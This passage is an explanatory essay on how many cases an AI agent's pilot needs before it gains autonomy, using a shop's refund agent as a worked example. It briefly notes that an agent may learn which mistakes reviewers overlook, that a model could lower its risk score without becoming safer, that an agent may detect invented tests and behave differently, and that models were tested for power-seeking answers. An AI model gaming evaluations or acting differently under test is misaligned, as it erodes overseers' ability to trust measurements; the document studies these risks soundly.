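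Combining classes can also hide a decline. Suppose the rate of unchanged approvals rises from 97% to 98.5% in class 1, which has 12,000 requests, and falls from 95% to 92% in class 2, which has 6,000. The first change adds 180 unchanged approvals and the second removes 180, so the combined rate stays at 96.3%. The shop would see no change even though the agent was getting worse at the more expensive refunds.

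### Published promotion rules

Several published schemes set out which results should earn an agent more autonomy. The simplest threshold, roughly 95% approval without changes, comes from Bala Priya C's *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval?* (2026), an article for people who run software systems. Jarmak notes that the article reports no measurement to support the figure. The refund agent would pass with 97%, and so would the version that made twice as many undue refunds. However, the article also advises most teams to require a person's decision for the vast majority of uses.

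Weber and Taneja state their rule more precisely. It promotes an agent from one tier to the next, for a single skill, under this condition:

Graduate(Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁) ⟺ (C1 ∧ C2) ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

An agent can be promoted only if its correction rate has fallen and is low enough, its work passes an automatic quality check where one is available, and a person has authorised the promotion.

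| Symbol | Meaning | Value proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lᵢ, Lᵢ₊₁ | The agent's current tier and the next one up | L0 to L2 |
| W_t | Window number t, a set of N consecutive outputs; windows don't overlap | None for N |
| c(x) | 1 if output x needed a person's correction, otherwise 0 | Observed |
| ρ(W) | The average of c(x) over a window, which is its correction rate | Observed |
| C1 | ρ(W_t) < ρ(W_t₋ₖ): the correction rate is lower than k windows earlier | k = 3 |
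| C2 | ρ(W_t) ≤ τ_corr: the correction rate is no higher than a set limit | None for τ_corr |
| SCORER | True if a validated automatic quality scorer is available | Depends on the system |
| Q1 | At least a proportion p of the window's outputs have a quality score Q(x) of τ or more | None for p or τ |
| H_auth | 1 if a person has recorded an authorisation, otherwise 0 | Must be 1 |
| ⟺, ∧, ∨, ¬ | "Exactly when", "and", "or", "not" | |

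The rule is still untested, and Weber and Taneja give a value for only one of its thresholds, k. The refund pilot shows how much the result depends on the others. Suppose the shop splits its 3,000 cases into six windows of 500, counts rejections as corrections, and finds 22, 18, 14, 13, 12 and 11 corrections in turn. The correction rate in the last window is 2.2%, down from 2.8% three windows earlier, so the agent meets C1. It also meets C2 if the limit is 3%, but not if it is 2%.

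An agent that never needs correction can't satisfy the C1 condition, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent that isn't improving will satisfy it nearly half the time by luck. In the example, the difference is only three cases in 500. The rule also treats a clumsy sentence and a payment to a stranger as equal, unless the optional scorer distinguishes them. It would be better to drop C1 and replace the single correction rate with separate limits for ordinary errors and serious failures.

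*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, does treat serious errors separately. A single critical error during the evaluation period blocks promotion, and the error rate must also be below the tier's threshold. The recommended period is at least three working cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. The team must also confirm that it can carry out the checks that the next tier requires. Because cycles measure time, a team with ten cases per cycle could promote its system as quickly as one with ten thousand, so the shop should also specify a minimum number of cases.

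*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, uses three measures:

- the share of incidents that the agent resolves correctly without a person
- the share of its actions that are unnecessary or wrong
- how often people override it

The agent must meet the thresholds for all three measures throughout a minimum period, so a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. However, correctly handing over a dangerous incident lowers the agent's score on the first measure, because the agent didn't resolve the incident alone. Counting correct escalations as successes would remove that penalty.

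*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, adds a requirement that every claim an agent makes about its work be verified or explicitly flagged before the agent may edit code and hand it back without approval at each step. For the refund agent, software could check the statement "the warehouse has confirmed this return" against the warehouse record. This would catch false reports, but not true reports that lead to bad decisions.

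### Comparing the agent with people

The clerks who reviewed the pilot's proposals can't serve as the human benchmark, because the proposals influenced them. If the shop audits clerks who handled similar requests unaided and finds that they were also wrong 1.5% of the time, then replacing the clerks with the agent under the pilot's conditions wouldn't noticeably change the number of wrong decisions. The comparison doesn't establish that 1.5% is acceptable, or that the agent and the clerks make the same kinds of mistake.

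An agent can match the clerks' overall error rate but make many more of its mistakes with one group of customers. Suppose the clerks and the agent each handle 3,000 valid requests and wrongly refuse 30 of them, or 1%. The clerks' mistakes are spread evenly across customers, but 20 of the agent's affect the 300 customers who wrote in a second language, so it wrongly refuses 6.7% of those customers and only 0.4% of the rest. The shop would need to compare error rates for each group before it could say the agent was as good as a clerk.

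It also helps to compare decisions case by case. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Another 110 got past both. Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110. If testers had caught more of the commands that auto mode missed, using both might have been worth the extra work, even if each one's overall miss rate had been the same.

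### What happens once promotion depends on the measure

A measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to improve it, which is often called Goodhart's law. If the refund agent needs 97% of its refunds approved unchanged to gain authority, its developers may improve the wording of its messages without fixing the wrong refunds. Clerks who want less work may let small errors pass, or fix them after approval, when the log won't record the correction. Managers may send difficult customers elsewhere. Each of these would raise the approval rate without improving the agent's decisions.

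The agent can adapt too if it learns from the same reviews. In Weber and Taneja's design, each correction also steers later outputs. The agent may well learn to do better work, but it could equally learn which mistakes a particular reviewer tends to overlook, and the correction rate would fall either way.

Jarmak recommends tracking a convenient measure against an independent one, since the convenient one can keep rising after quality has peaked. The shop's random checks of returned parcels can serve as the independent measure if staff outside the refund project choose the parcels, keep the choice secret until the agent has decided, and leave the results out of the agent's training. If the share of the agent's decisions approved without changes rises while the share of wrong refunds in these checks stays the same, the shop should stop using the approval rate to decide whether to give the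 agent more authority.

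## How many cases a pilot needs

In the refund pilot, the agent handled 3,000 class 1 requests and never proposed paying the wrong person. Whether that is enough cases depends on how often the shop could accept such a mistake. It is about ten times as many as the shop needs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but only a tenth of what it needs to rule out 1 in 10,000.

### The zero-failure test

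Let p be the agent's true rate of serious failure. The chance that a single case is clean is 1 − p, so if the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop wants a pilot long enough that an agent failing at the tolerated rate would probably fail at least once. If the shop accepts a 5% chance of passing such an agent by luck, it has to solve this equation:

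(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p. Equivalently, the upper bound after n clean cases is roughly 3 ÷ n, which is known as the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. They credit it to Hanley and restrict it to more than 30 patients, because it overstates the bound in smaller groups.

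| Tolerated rate | Clean cases needed | Time at class 1's full volume | Time at class 3's full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Less than a day | Four or five days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About a week | About six weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | Two and a half months | 15 months |

The shop might well want the last row's tolerated rate of 0.01% for class 3, where the harm from a mistake has no fixed limit. The pilot would then need every class 3 request for 15 months, with the same model and instructions throughout, and the shop would probably want to replace the model long before then.

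Even the class 1 plan is slightly too short. The shop planned to run review after action on a tenth of its customers for two months, which would yield about 2,400 cases and an upper bound of 0.125%. Testing a tolerated rate of 0.1% would take another two weeks.

Informal rules usually require far fewer cases. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examines the common practice of trusting an agent with a type of action after ten clean approvals. Ten clean cases can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Taneja and Weber, who are describing their own company's product, calculate that an operator's stated policy would require 3 to 15 times as much evidence. By the formula above, that corresponds to tolerated failure rates of about 10% to 2%, which are still very lenient for anything serious.

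### Pilots with some failures

When a pilot has failures, the upper bound is the rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 5% of the time. For k failures in n cases, the bound U solves

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. This is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure formula. A spreadsheet can calculate it as BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

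| Error in the refund pilot | Cases out of 3,000 | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong person | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| Refund not due at all | 15 | 0.50% | 0.77% |
| Wrong amount | 19 | 0.63% | 0.93% |
| Either kind of money error | 34 | 1.13% | 1.51% |

At a true rate of 0.77%, the agent would propose about 23 undue refunds in 3,000 cases on average, and would propose 15 or fewer only one time in twenty. The pilot therefore supports promotion on this measure if the shop tolerates such errors in 1% of cases, but not if it tolerates them in only 0.6%, even though the observed rate is below that limit.

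These bounds account for chance but not for errors the clerks missed. If clerks notice only three quarters of payments to the wrong person, 3,000 clean cases count as only 2,250, and the upper bound rises from 0.10% to 0.13%. The same correction applies to the 15 rejections.

A pilot also needs enough cases in which the particular failure could occur. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a wrong currency, and allows automatic processing only if the upper bound on each error's rate is below its limit. It counts the fields in which the error could occur, not the documents. Suppose the refund agent could confuse two customers only when they share a surname, which happens in one request in ten. The pilot then contains 300 relevant cases, and the upper bound on the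 error rate for those customers is about 1%.

The earlier figure of $2 a request for payments to strangers is an upper bound. It assumes that these payments happen at the highest rate the pilot can't rule out, so the true cost is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can backfire when used in later calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of them compounds the pessimism. For example, if the shop lists ten kinds of serious failure, sees none of them in 3,000 cases and adds up the ten bounds, it gets 1%. But the pilot had no serious failures of any kind, so the bound on all ten together is still 0.1%.

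### The chance that a good system passes

The zero-failure test rejects many systems whose failure rate is within the tolerated limit. Suppose the tolerated rate is 0.1% and the agent's true rate is half that. Its chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or 22%. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 58,000, far below the 1 in 1,000 the shop tolerates.

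The 5% is the chance that a given bad agent will pass the test, so passing doesn't make an agent 95% likely to be safe. Suppose shops test 100 agents, of which ten have half the tolerated rate and the other 90 are just above it. About two of the good agents will pass, along with four or five of the bad ones, so most of the agents that pass will be bad.

Good systems are more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures. The test in each row below limits the chance of passing to 5% for an agent whose failure rate is the tolerated 0.1%.

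| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing at half the tolerated rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | About 10,510 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | About 16,960 | 77% | Over 99% |

If the shop has reason to think the agent's failure rate is well below the limit, it should allow two failures and plan for about 6,290 cases. Distinguishing an agent that fails at half the limit from one that fails at the limit takes much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying systems that learn by trial and error, finds the same pattern at a looser standard. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, a tester needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

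The shop has to choose the number of allowed failures before it starts. If it plans for 2,995 cases, sees one failure and only then extends the pilot, it gives the agent a second chance to pass that the 5% doesn't account for. The shop also has to be able to accept the harm from the failures it allows. If it reviews actions only after the agent has taken them, ten failures could mean that ten customers' details went to strangers.

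Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good product the *producer's risk* and the chance of accepting a bad one the *consumer's risk*. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes setting both risks in advance and calculating the length of the test from them. Rules of thumb often account for only one. STAT T&E COE (2013), an American military centre for test design, criticises the popular rule of testing equipment for three times the required average time between failures and allowing one failure. Equipment twice as reliable as required would fail that test 44% of the time.

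The 5% consumer's risk is also a choice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, should reduce the 5% to 1%. For a harm rate of 0.1%, the zero-failure formula then gives 4,603 cases, and the paper's own more demanding model gives 9,204. A shop deciding about $20 refunds could reasonably accept a consumer's risk of 10%.

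### Cases that aren't independent

The formulas assume that each case is an independent test of the agent, but cases often share a cause of failure. If the agent misunderstands the returns policy for one brand of shoes, it may get every refund for those shoes wrong, so 30 requests about them are closer to one test than to 30.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), then

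effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 3,000 requests come from 100 product lines with 30 requests each, and the correlation is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the pilot is equivalent to about 770 independent cases. The upper bound on the rate of payments to the wrong person rises from 0.1% to 0.39%. The correction was designed for averages, so it is only approximate for rare failures. A pilot with no such failures also provides no data for estimating their correlation, so the shop can estimate it from more common errors, such as wrong amounts, or make a cautious guess.

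Varying the cases helps more than adding similar ones. With the same correlation, 1,000 product lines with three requests each would be worth 2,500 independent cases. Repeating old cases adds little, so running the agent ten times on each of 300 past requests doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases. Developers' published safety results raise this problem too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one result from each of several companies. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and the number of attempts in Google's Gemini report ranged from 5 to 30, depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly in the zero-failure formula, and a 0% reported without a denominator can't be used in any formula.

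### Trying until the result is clean

If a bad agent has a 5% chance of passing one pilot, it has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing at least one of five. The shop might keep repeating the pilot with the same agent without intending to cheat, because the team finds a plausible excuse for each failure, such as a faulty warehouse scanner.

A rule that restarts the count after every failure is worse. An agent whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 will eventually have 2,995 clean cases in a row, after an average of about 19,000 cases, or about seven weeks at class 1's full volume. Restarting is right if someone repairs the agent after a failure, but the shop should use a stricter standard for each new attempt because it can't be sure that the repair changed anything.

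Trying several settings on the same results has a similar effect. Suppose the shop compares ten confidence thresholds and picks whichever looks best. Each could pass by luck, so the best result tends to overstate how well that threshold works. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes testing all the candidate rules together, to keep the chance of approving any rule that breaks the error limit below a chosen figure. The organisation then picks the approved rule that automates the most work. The simplest method is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates. With ten thresholds, each has to pass at 0.5%, which raises the requirement from 2,995 clean cases to 5,296, counting only cases that the agent would decide at that threshold.

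### Sequential tests

Managers will want to look at the results before the pilot ends. Stopping early because of a serious failure doesn't create false passes. But if managers check the results every week and promote the agent as soon as they look good enough, an agent that should fail gets another chance each week to pass by luck.

A *sequential test* lets the shop check the results after every case and still keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an imagined gambler. For the refund agent, she would start with $1 and bet on each case that the agent's failure rate is below the tolerated 0.1%. A clean case multiplies her money by 1.0005, and a failure roughly halves it. If the true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, her gains and losses balance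 on average, and if it is higher, she loses money on average.

A gambler who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20, however long she plays. The shop can therefore promote the agent as soon as her money reaches $20. This takes about 6,000 cases with no failures, twice the 2,995 needed for the zero-failure test, and each failure adds about 1,400. An agent that fails at half the tolerated rate would need about 19,500 cases on average, or seven weeks of class 1. It will pass eventually if the shop keeps going, whereas it would fail the zero-failure test 78% of the time.

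Larger bets would shorten a pilot with no failures but increase the loss from each failure. The shop has to fix the size of each bet before seeing the case. The method still assumes that the cases represent later use and that someone recognises every failure.

Li, Hays and colleagues apply this approach to the chance that the next case will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. This is useful when a developer can prevent known failures from recurring but worries about unknown ones. They tried it on records of real coding agents, where it gave tighter bounds than a standard estimate corrected for repeated looks. However, the bound covers only new kinds of failure, so an agent that makes the same known mistake in one case out of ten could pass.

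### Pooling results across classes

If the shop combines risk classes, a shorter pilot can appear sufficient. If the agent handled all 20,000 monthly requests without a serious failure, the upper bound on its overall rate of serious failures would be 0.015%. But only 2,000 of those requests are in class 3, where the upper bound would be 0.15%. Most of the combined evidence comes from the 12,000 small refunds with a confirmed return, which reveal little about whether the agent can judge a claim without one.

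The pooled figure is valid only for the shop's usual mix of requests. But if the shop keeps the classes apart, a narrow one may take years to collect enough cases. The shop may then be able to use other evidence, such as targeted testing, but it shouldn't fill the gap with easier cases.

### Why testing can't establish extremely low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 examine what testing can prove about software whose failure might kill hundreds of people. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts with a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

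They assume that the software has a constant failure rate, λ, so that its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). They also assume that the observer has no prior opinion and considers every value of λ equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, high values of λ have become implausible. Averaging e^(−λt) over the values that remain gives a simple result:

chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

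Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, it must already have run cleanly for a billion, which is about 114,000 years. On the same assumptions, the refund agent, after 3,000 clean cases, has only a 20% chance of handling the next 12,000, a month of class 1 cases, without paying the wrong person.

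Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. So they work out how much prior confidence an observer would need. In one of their examples, the software should have a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An observer who is satisfied after the test must have believed beforehand that the software had a 46% chance of lasting that long. The observer's confidence rises by only four percentage points, so the case for the software depends almost entirely on whatever justified the earlier belief.

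Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion with conventional statistics. They start from the same (1 − p)ⁿ model and consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, which gives an average time to failure of ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, and one running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. One failure isn't enough to distinguish a good system from one that fails ten times as often. To limit the chance of rejecting a good system to 5% and the chance of accepting a bad one to 1%, the tester needs three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

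Both papers discuss ways to shorten the wait. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones, so each further gain takes more testing. A repair may also introduce a new fault, which only more testing can reveal.

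Another approach is to run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers can't confirm independence at that level without the long testing they hoped to avoid. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

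The most practical reply is that computers can run tests much faster than events happen in the world. Butler and Finelli's own figures support this for slow systems. A flight controller that takes ten readings a second needs over a million years of testing, but a system that makes one decision a day, and can be tested on ten decisions a second, needs about 16 months. The refund agent is much more like the second system. A replay could put 30,000 old class 3 requests through it in days, although old records don't always show the right answer. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap simulation has made much longer tests feasible, but say the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

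Some readers cited the 1993 argument as proof that nobody can ever show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini answer that they never set a universal limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. Systems range from a nuclear shutdown program that may be a few lines long to a vast air traffic control system. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which is why the zero-failure formula can be reassuring for refunds and discouraging for miles driven without a death.

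When testing falls short, some engineers would abandon failure rates for software and rely on good development practice instead, as the certification rules for airliners did. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't guarantee a reliable product, and that nobody had collected much evidence about how often it produces one. They think an organisation should state how confident it is, even if it has little ground for confidence before the system enters service. This seems right, because a regulator who accepts good practice in place of a number is still taking a risk without estimating its size.

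The alternative is to design the system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which no safety case could be based on critical software failing less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate equipment. The shop can guard against paying the wrong person in a similar way. If the payment software sends each refund only to the account on record for that order, the agent can't redirect the money, and the shop has to verify one short rule instead of collecting 30,000 clean cases.

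## Evidence on failures too rare for a pilot to show

Sending each refund only to the account on record for the order won't help if the agent picks the wrong order. Suppose the agent makes this mistake only when two customers with the same name have returned the same product. About one class 1 request in 1,000 involves such a match, and the agent confuses the customers in 1% of those, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. At 12,000 requests a month, the shop would pay the wrong customer about once every eight months. The pilot's 3,000 requests would include only about three such matches. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by counting error-free requests would take 25 months of class 1 requests.

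The shop can learn about such failures sooner by deliberately testing dangerous cases, extrapolating from cases in which the agent came closest to failing, studying near misses, or estimating the probability of each step that leads to the harm. Each method uses an assumption in place of some of the missing cases, and its result is no more reliable than that assumption.

### Testing dangerous cases on purpose

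The shop could copy old requests and change the names until it has 10,000 requests with lookalikes. An agent that confuses 1% of them will make about 100 mistakes, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate for lookalikes at about 1.2%. In 10,000 ordinary requests, only about ten would include lookalikes, so the agent would probably make no mistakes.

The 1% applies only to lookalikes, so the shop has to convert it into a rate for ordinary use. *Importance sampling* is the general method for doing this. The tester deliberately includes more dangerous cases than real use would, then weights each failure to compensate:

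estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ), summing over all n test cases

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails on case xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that case in real use, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

Suppose the shop runs 20,000 tests, half of them with lookalikes. Lookalikes make up 0.1% of real requests and 50% of the test, so each failure on one has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. A hundred such failures give an estimated failure rate of 100 × 0.002 ÷ 20,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary requests have a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would add 1 in 10,000 and make the estimate 11 times as high.

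Even if the agent handles all 10,000 ordinary requests correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for them is 0.03%, which is 30 times the rate the shop calculated for lookalikes. Targeted testing can measure only the dangers the shop knows about. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) derives the same estimator for vehicle testing, on the condition that every case possible in real use is also possible in the test. A dangerous kind of case that never appears in the test adds nothing to the estimated failure rate.

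The shop also has to know how common lookalikes are. If it expands into a country where many people share a few surnames, and lookalikes rise to 1 request in 200, the failure rate rises fivefold even though the agent hasn't changed. Thieves could raise the failure rate further by opening accounts under other customers' names. The agent may also detect that an invented request is a test and behave differently.

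Importance sampling can save a lot of time in driving simulations. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) simulated ordinary motorway traffic from records of people driving in Michigan. For each manoeuvre available to the cars around the test car, their software multiplied how often human drivers make it by how likely it was to cause a crash. When a nearby car had a dangerous option, the simulation made that car more likely to take it and let the others drive normally. This changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the test car.

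Researchers tested two driving programs in 400-metre runs and counted how many runs it took to estimate each program's crash rate to within about 30%.

| Driving program | Average miles per crash | Runs needed in ordinary traffic | Runs needed with dangerous manoeuvres added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on standard models of driver behaviour | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 |
| Trained by trial and error | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 |

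The method needed about 500 times fewer runs than ordinary simulation for one program and 6,000 times fewer for the safer one. The larger saving for the safer program is encouraging because ordinary simulation handles rare failures worst. The weights greatly affect the estimated crash rate. The safer program crashed in 4.6% of the runs with added dangers, but it would crash in about one run in six million in ordinary traffic.

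These figures are only as realistic as the simulated traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues used records of highway driving in daylight on dry roads, so their crash rates don't cover rain, darkness or pedestrians, and running more of the same tests wouldn't fill those gaps.

### Importance sampling for language models

Dangerous inputs are harder to identify in advance for a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address a narrower problem by estimating the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed question. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate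 a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's internals and relies on another language model to decide which answers are harmful. An estimate for one question also reveals little about paraphrases of it. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 paraphrases.

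*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the idea to inputs instead of answers. Its method learns which inputs a model tends to fail on and samples more of them. For models with error rates between about 0.1% and 0.01%, the paper reports estimates with a standard error of about 1% of the error rate. Plain sampling would need around 100 million cases to be as precise at an error rate of 0.01%.

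Difficult test questions are a poor guide to the failure rate in real use if nobody knows how to weight them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares failure rates on deliberately challenging prompts with rates from simulated conversations that resemble real use. The simulation better predicted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would produce disallowed content after release in six of nine categories, including all four in which the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But very rare failures may not occur in a simulation of typical conversations, just as they may not occur in a pilot.

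### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

A system that never fails in a test will still have come closer to failing in some cases than in others. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every prompt has its own probability of producing a failure. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each question once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times.

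Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. Most of them work at Anthropic. They measure the probability for each prompt in a small evaluation, look at how the highest ones grow as the number of prompts increases, and assume that the growth continues. An invented example shows the pattern they expect:

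| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt produces a failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

If the riskiest of 1,000 prompts fails one time in 10,000, and the number of zeros in that figure halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, then the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would fail one time in 10. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures.

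To find this pattern in real data, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives −(ln n + b) ÷ a, the score that about one prompt in n will exceed. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, one of which, the Gumbel, produces a straight line on this scale.

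In the main experiment, a language model wrote prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used evaluations of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across as many as 500,000 prompts. When these forecasts were based on 1,000 prompts, the average error was a factor of about 20.

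Even an error that large may be tolerable here, because a developer who learns that the riskiest prompt will fail between 1% and 50% of the time knows that the model needs more work.

The forecasts were less accurate when no likely failure had yet appeared in the evaluation, which is when a developer would most need them. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether different background instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that increased its own power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no instruction in the evaluation had yet pushed that probability above 50%.

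Most of the experiments on dangerous substances also measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, because that requires little computation, although a model could express the same information in many other ways. All the forecasts depend on later prompts resembling those in the evaluation, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

A later test was less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real chatbot conversations to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

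They trace such errors to the assumptions that the highest scores stay close to the straight line far beyond the data and that the evaluation includes the riskiest kinds of prompt. In one of their test sets, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 891 prompts usually contained at least one of these attacks, but a sample of 44 usually contained none, so a line fitted to the smaller sample described only the milder prompts.

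Angell and colleagues had more success when they used about 2,300 paraphrased questions to predict the worst risk among 5,400 others. But this was a much easier test, because the second set was little more than twice as large and came from the same collection.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst risks. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. For example, they scored one model on whether it revealed a password at the start of its reply, and it could have learned to reveal the password later. They checked for this and found no leaks, but a developer who trains a model this way would need a similar check on measures that the training didn't use.

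The shop could test the method by running each of 1,000 old requests through the agent 100 times and recording how often it picks the wrong order. The forecast might be reasonable if the agent's risk of confusion rises gradually as customers' details become more alike. It would fail for a returned box with a brick in it, because the agent will approve that refund nearly every time. Its chance of error on most other requests is close to zero, so there are no intermediate error rates to extrapolate from.

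### When near misses predict serious failures

Near misses come from ordinary work, so the shop can study them without inventing cases. The belief that they predict serious accidents goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who proposed in the 1930s that workplaces have 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Safety managers have drawn this ratio as a triangle ever since. If it held everywhere, a company could estimate its risk of a fatal accident by counting much smaller accidents.

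The ratio has weak support. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Fred Manuele, in a 2002 book, criticised Heinrich for changing it without explanation in later editions of Heinrich's own book. Whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes matters more. Yorio and Moore (2018) treat the claim that they do as separate from the claim that the triangle exists, and note that recent research had challenged both.

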